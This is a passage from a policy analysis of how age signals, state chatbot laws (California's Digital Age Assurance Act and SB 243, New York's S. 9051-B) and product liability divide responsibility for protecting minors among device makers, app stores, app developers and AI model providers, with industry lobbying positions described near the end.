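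This ranking suits a website that only needs to block children better than it suits an AI model. Parental controls can keep a teenager out of the calorie app, but they don't provide the age information its model would need to answer a 15-year-old differently from an adult. For that, the developer needs at least the second option, a signal from the device.

Knodel and colleagues compare methods of checking a user's age by how well they work and how much they reduce privacy. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They find that self-declaration barely affects privacy but is not very accurate, and that stronger methods expose more data. An ID reveals far more than an age, and the companies that copy it rarely publish how long they keep the copy. Face scans carry a special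 risk because people can't replace their face after a breach, as they could a password.

Knodel and colleagues are more worried than Lueks and colleagues about relying on the device. An operating system that reports age to every app could later report other characteristics, and governments could pressure the few companies that control it. They therefore prefer several limited methods, spread across services, devices and networks, so that no company holds all the information. One of the four authors works for Vodafone, a network operator, and another for Qoria, which sells child-safety software, so their employers could benefit from a larger role for networks and parental controls.

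Splitting the work of identifying users among companies protects privacy only if each company holds different information. If the phone, the store and the app each keep a copy of the same ID, a thief has three places to steal it from. If the phone kept the birth date, the calorie app kept the age bracket and the model provider received only narrow instructions, someone who broke into the provider's servers might find the teenager's messages but not the teenager's birth date or age bracket.

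## Liability and incentives: who wants which layer to know

A company can have a legal reason not to learn a user's age. Many laws that protect minors apply only when a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. For example, California's chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to give regular reminders to take a break, but only to users they know are minors. An operator can therefore limit this duty by not asking users their age.

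### One teenager under California's Act

Legislators wrote the Digital Age Assurance Act partly so that developers could no longer "turn a blind eye" to children in apps meant for older users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the bill amending the act.

Suppose the 15-year-old's phone reports "13 to 15" to the calorie app. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, the developer has actual knowledge of that age range even if it willfully disregards the signal, for example by leaving it unread in a database. The developer can't avoid liability by not requesting the signal either, because the Act requires the request. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one. If an app with 1,000 young users never requested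 a signal, the maximum would be $2.5 million if the violation was negligent and $7.5 million if it was intentional. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so the teenager's parents could not.

The Act leaves it to other laws to determine what the developer must do about a 900-calorie diet once it knows the user's age, and SB 243's special rules for minors don't mention dieting. But if the teenager came to harm, the parents' lawyers could argue in an ordinary negligence case that the developer knew it was giving the plan to a child.

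Suppose the phone reports "18 or over" because a parent entered the wrong birth year. A developer that has made a good-faith effort to comply with the Act isn't liable for the erroneous signal. The operating system's maker and the app store have the same protection, and they also aren't liable for the developer's conduct. This protection may extend beyond the Act, because the good-faith rule isn't expressly limited to liability under "this title", as the rule on shared devices is. A developer sued under SB 243 might therefore try to rely on it.

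Clear and convincing evidence that a user is a different age still overrides the signal. The original Act left open whether a developer with such evidence would have actual knowledge of both ages. The Motion Picture Association, a trade group for film studios, pointed this out, and under the amended Act the evidence replaces the signal.

| Rule in the Act | What it encourages a developer to do |
|---|---|
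| Receiving a signal counts as actual knowledge | Build settings for minors, or shut minors out |
| Clear and convincing evidence overrides the signal | Act on evidence it already has, but avoid looking for more |
| Good faith protects against erroneous signals | Request signals on time and trust them |
| No liability under the Act for other users of a shared device | Spend little on detecting borrowed devices |
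| Penalties rise with the number of affected children | Start with the apps that have the most young users |

### The cost of looking further

The override covers only information "otherwise available to the developer". Nothing in the Act requires a developer to search for it.

Suppose two calorie apps each have 1,000 child users whose phones report them as adults. The first developer relies on that signal. The second also checks conversations and finds unmistakable evidence that 600 of the users are children. It must treat those 600 as minors, which means fewer features and more legal duties, and it risks up to $4.5 million in penalties if it willfully ignores the evidence. The first developer can go on treating all 1,000 as adults. Because checking brings more work and more legal risk, the first developer has a reason not to do it.

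The strength of this incentive depends on what counts as "clear and convincing", which American courts usually take to mean "highly probable". In the earlier example of a million accounts, suppose the developer applies the stricter threshold to users whose phones report that they are adults. The classifier flags about 49,000 of them, of whom 32,000 are minors. A two-in-three chance that a flagged user is a minor is probably not enough to override the phone's signal. A developer might therefore be able to use a classifier to make the model more careful without acquiring knowledge of anyone's age.

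A plain statement such as "I'm in ninth grade" is stronger evidence of age, and the developer may have thousands of such statements in stored chats that nobody has read. The attorney general could argue that the information was available to the developer all along. The developer would answer that it can't willfully disregard a message it has never seen.

The override also applies when a phone reports too young an age. If the phone reports "13 to 15" but the developer has convincing evidence that the user is 30, the developer must treat the user as an adult. Adults can usually buy more and use more features, so a developer has a commercial reason to look for adults reported as minors and little reason to look for minors reported as adults.

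### Will developers shut minors out?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that the Act will lead to censorship even though it bans no content, because the state will in effect outsource the censorship to developers. Once a developer knows that a user is a minor, it may be liable under other laws, such as California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. EFF expects many developers to avoid the risk by excluding minors from their apps, most of which minors have a constitutional right to use.

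Companies already respond to young users by excluding them. Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API in apps that minors are likely to access, and Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to teenagers. Neither decision resulted from this Act, but both show that exclusion is a realistic choice. A small app with 3% teenage users would lose only that share by blocking them, while a good teenage mode could take months to build and test.

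Legislators considered a version of this problem when the Motion Picture Association wanted developers to be able to tell app stores to keep minors out and, in return, be exempt from the Act. The committee's analysis rejected the idea because any developer that disliked the rules could then bar minors, cutting them off from valuable content and taking the decision away from families. The rejection removes one reward for excluding minors, but the Act does not stop a developer from requesting the signal, as required, and then turning away everyone under 18.

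EFF's objection is therefore good, especially for small apps whose duties toward minors are vague. A developer who knows exactly which steps will satisfy the law has less reason to exclude teenagers than one who has to guess. But if developers didn't know users' ages, the 15-year-old would get the adult version of the calorie app.

### What chatbot laws require, and of whom

Most of SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, whatever their age. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable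 measures against sexually explicit material.

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that deciding which chatbots fit this description may require subjective judgments. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that only answers questions about food, but it might cover one that remembers a user's bad week and asks how they are feeling.

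New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), is much broader. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer service bots. It lists a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery, claims to be human, and outputs that facilitate disordered eating. An operator may offer these only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor.

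The law uses the term "actual knowledge", but the law firm Fox Rothschild points out that it effectively requires operators to check ages. The Business Council, an employers' group, objected to an earlier draft in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), arguing that the actual-knowledge standard conflicts with the age check and that the check would affect every adult. In the final text, an operator has to satisfy both conditions, so ignorance of a user's age is no defense. A company that doesn't check ages must give everyone the restricted version. California's Act creates the opposite incentive.

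California's age signal will often not be enough in New York. Until New York's attorney general issues rules, an operator may rely on a self-declared age only when the user claims to be a minor. If a phone reports "13 to 15" based on a typed birth date, that would be enough for the operator to restrict the user, but "18 or over" from the same source wouldn't be enough to lift restrictions.

| | California SB 243 | New York S. 9051-B |
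|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 for most duties | January 1, 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs | Most that hold an ongoing conversation |
| When the rules for minors apply | When the operator knows the user is a minor | Unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |

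One item on New York's list could prevent useful safeguards. The law treats it as unsafe for a chatbot to use information about the user's health from a previous session or from more than 12 hours ago. Read literally, this would stop the calorie assistant from using last week's weight unless the user had passed an age check. It might also stop ChatGPT from remembering signs of suicidal thinking in a teenager's next conversation. The attorney general can write rules under the law and may need to clarify this item.

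California has since gone further. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor signed a set of child-safety bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. A June draft of SB 1119, one of two parallel chatbot bills, would have limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours per day. It would also have allowed penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation and let injured minors sue.

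Neither SB 243 nor New York's law clearly reaches a model provider behind another company's app. The text of SB 243 in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* defines an operator as anyone who offers people in California a service for talking to companion chatbots. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that this includes companies that offer a chatbot they didn't develop. If the calorie app's assistant qualified as a companion chatbot, the app's developer would be the operator, while the model provider sells to the developer and doesn't deal directly with the user. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to users, it is the operator.

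New York's law similarly applies to whoever "provides" the chatbot to a user. An earlier State Senate draft also made a "chatbot developer" responsible, but the final version doesn't. A court could infer from this change that legislators chose to leave out companies further up the supply chain. The law does cover an operator's affiliates, so a company couldn't avoid responsibility by putting its model and its app in separate subsidiaries.

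New York also voids contract terms that make people take on an operator's liability in exchange for using its products. This protects the chatbot's users but probably not the calorie app's developer, whose contract with the model provider can still make the developer responsible for what the model writes.

A federal law could replace much of this. KJZZ's *Arizona AG joins coalition opposing federal bill* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed the House's KIDS Act in May. They said the bill, which covers AI chatbots, would broadly override state laws on online harm to minors and lacked a meaningful duty of care, an obligation to foresee harm from a product and reasonably try to prevent it. The Senate's S. 5090 would require the operating system to check ages, so it wouldn't require an outside model provider to do so.

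### Suing the company behind the chatbot

Besides relying on chatbot laws, families can bring ordinary product liability and negligence claims, which may reach companies further up the supply chain.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024. He had talked extensively with one of Character.AI's characters. Character.AI ran the app, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology, staff and money to it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case and allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

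Under a widely followed rule in American product law, a component's maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A provider that only sells access to its model is much less involved in the finished app than Google allegedly was, so the family of the teenager with the calorie app would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. That would be easier if the model had written a starvation diet for a user who said they were 15 than if it had received only a one-line request.

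The Raine family's suit against OpenAI concerns a provider with its own chatbot. In November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms, which require people under 18 to have a parent's consent to use ChatGPT. Age prediction may weaken that defense in later cases. If OpenAI's system had classified a user as a teenager, the company could hardly claim that the user had hidden their age.

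### The case for keeping developers responsible

Winecoff and Cooper, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, made the fullest argument for assigning responsibility to developers in July 2026. They limit it to laws that require safer settings for young people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm comes from how an app works, and only its developer can change the design, notifications or moderation.
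2. The duty to protect minors should fall on whoever can act on a user's age, so it should fall on developers.
3. Developers may get the age from somebody else but remain responsible for the result, as a restaurant is responsible for safe food even though it buys the ingredients.
4. Developers should choose their source of age information, because a law that prescribes one source would discourage better methods.
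5. If the law involves device companies at all, it should only require mobile operating systems to supply a private age signal to apps that need it.

California only partly follows this scheme. It leaves the use of the signal to developers, but it makes the signal the primary indicator of age, has stores help pass it on, and covers computers as well as phones.

Winecoff and Cooper focus on mobile devices because teenagers mostly use phones. They cite surveys in which 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, and 90% of British parents of 13- to 17-year-olds said their child went online by phone, compared with 59% by laptop. They also point to features such as nighttime notifications and infinite scroll, which are most powerful on a phone. This reasoning suits social media better than chatbots, because a dangerous diet plan from a chatbot is just as dangerous when a teenager reads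 it on a laptop.

They acknowledge that small developers might struggle with these duties and suggest limiting the law to services with many users or the greatest risks. That limit would also answer part of EFF's objection, since a developer outside the law would have no reason to exclude anyone.

The argument is weakest at its first step when the developer uses another company's model. The calorie app's developer controls the screens, system prompt and choice of provider, but not how the provider trained the model or when the provider will replace it. Transluce's comparison of chatbots and APIs suggests that much of an app's safety comes from the model, which the developer can't change.

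The restaurant comparison supports the same conclusion. A restaurant can inspect its ingredients, but a supplier that sells it contaminated meat can be liable too. Winecoff and Cooper expect developers to manage their suppliers through contracts and audits, but a small developer has little power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Developers should still carry the main duty, because they decide what the app is for and can learn the user's age. But the model provider should be responsible for what only it controls. Its duties could include testing how its models treat users who are clearly minors, publishing the results, and warning developers before it replaces a model. None of this would require the provider to know any particular user's age.

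### Chokepoints and shared liability

The opposing argument is that store-based checks are easier to enforce. Google's store has more than 1.8 million apps and Apple's has nearly 2 million. Supporters call the stores a "chokepoint" because regulators can supervise two companies far more easily than all the apps' developers. Winecoff and Cooper reply that this convenience depends on Apple and Google continuing to dominate the market, and that safety laws shouldn't need a duopoly to work.

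Model providers are also a chokepoint for AI. A few providers serve many thousands of apps, and unlike app stores, they process the conversations. A rule about how models respond to users who are obviously minors would therefore improve many apps at once, including those whose developers do nothing. It wouldn't reach apps that run open models on their own servers, and it wouldn't help when the conversation gives no clue to the user's age.

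A law that makes only one company liable gives the others little reason to help. Some participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Thomson describe thought such laws were unlikely to work, because reducing harm requires cooperation. If only app developers are liable, Apple gains little by telling them how it determined a user's age, and a model provider gains little by adding an age field to its API.

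California's Act spreads duties more widely but only partly solves this problem. An operating system's maker can be penalized for failing to send a signal, but not for sending a false one in good faith, so it has little reason to notice that thousands of children's accounts have adult birth dates. Winecoff and Cooper would let developers go to another supplier, but on an iPhone only Apple can supply the operating system's signal. The developer's alternative is to pay a verification firm and ask users for a selfie or an ID.

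If device companies were liable for every false age, they would probably demand documents from everyone. A more sensible rule would make them liable for losing or altering the age a parent entered, which they can prevent without collecting anything more.

### Who wants the duty to fall elsewhere

**Meta** has argued since 2023 that parents should approve teenagers' downloads in the app store. Winecoff and Cooper attribute lawmakers' interest in making app stores and operating systems handle age to lobbying by service providers, most notably Meta. Meta owns Instagram and Facebook but has no major phone operating system or app store, so Apple and Google would do most of the work. Meta would still receive the age signal and so know which of its users are young.

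Other app makers worry about having to check ages themselves. Fortune describes a coalition of companies that depend on Apple's and Google's platforms, and reports that checking ages could expose app makers to costly lawsuits and require a complex new system.

**Apple**, by contrast, argues that apps with age-restricted content should check ages, not the app store. Its *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025) compares the store to a shopping mall, where the shop that sells alcohol checks IDs but the food court doesn't. It adds that many American children have no government ID, so their parents would have to hand over even more documents if the store checked ages. This position spares Apple from handling the documents and bearing the liability. It is also a good argument about privacy, and Winecoff and Cooper, who don't share Apple's commercial interest, likewise want fewer companies to receive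 age information.

Google praised California's original age-signal bill as a "thoughtful approach", according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*. The bill let operating system providers rely on unverified ages and protected them if those ages were wrong. Texas's requirement to verify ages in the app store is much more demanding.

Apple and Google have both lobbied for lighter duties. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes many of their lobbyists going to Arizona when the state considered app store bills. McConvey's *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* reported on the campaign over liability in October 2026.

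The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2991*, a bill also called the Mobile Ecosystem Responsibility Act, would require app stores to ask for an age and let developers receive an age signal if sharing had been agreed. It would also protect stores that acted in good faith, rule out private lawsuits, and make developers solely liable for correctly identifying whether the law covered their apps.

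Meta backed Alabama's app store law, and CCIA, a trade group for Apple and Google, sued over it in October. *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the state's attorney general is asking parents to help write the rules. *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama's App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment* (Jones, 2026) sets out the group's free-speech objection.

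**OpenAI** has supported some regulation of chatbots. According to PYMNTS, it called California's 2025 legislation a "meaningful move forward". In early 2026, it and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and chatbots, but dropped it after child-safety and civil society groups criticized both the content and the process. OpenAI already has an age predictor and a teenage version of ChatGPT, so rules that require them would cost it less than they would cost a new competitor. The American Innovators Network similarly said SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Although OpenAI has supported duties on its own chatbot, its API contract leaves responsibility for an app's users with the developer.

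**Adult sites** would generally prefer the device to do the checking. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, asked Apple, Google and Microsoft in 2025 to support age checks on devices. Site-by-site checks drive some visitors to competitors that ignore the law, while a check on the device could apply to every site. Aylo would also avoid much of the cost and would not need to handle visitors' documents.

**Age-check vendors** stand to lose the most if phones supply users' ages, because that free signal could replace many of the checks that websites now buy from them. Their trade body, AVPA, argues against relying on the device alone, partly because families share devices. Sharing also weakens the face scans and ID checks that its members sell, since these are done at sign-up and someone else may use the device later.
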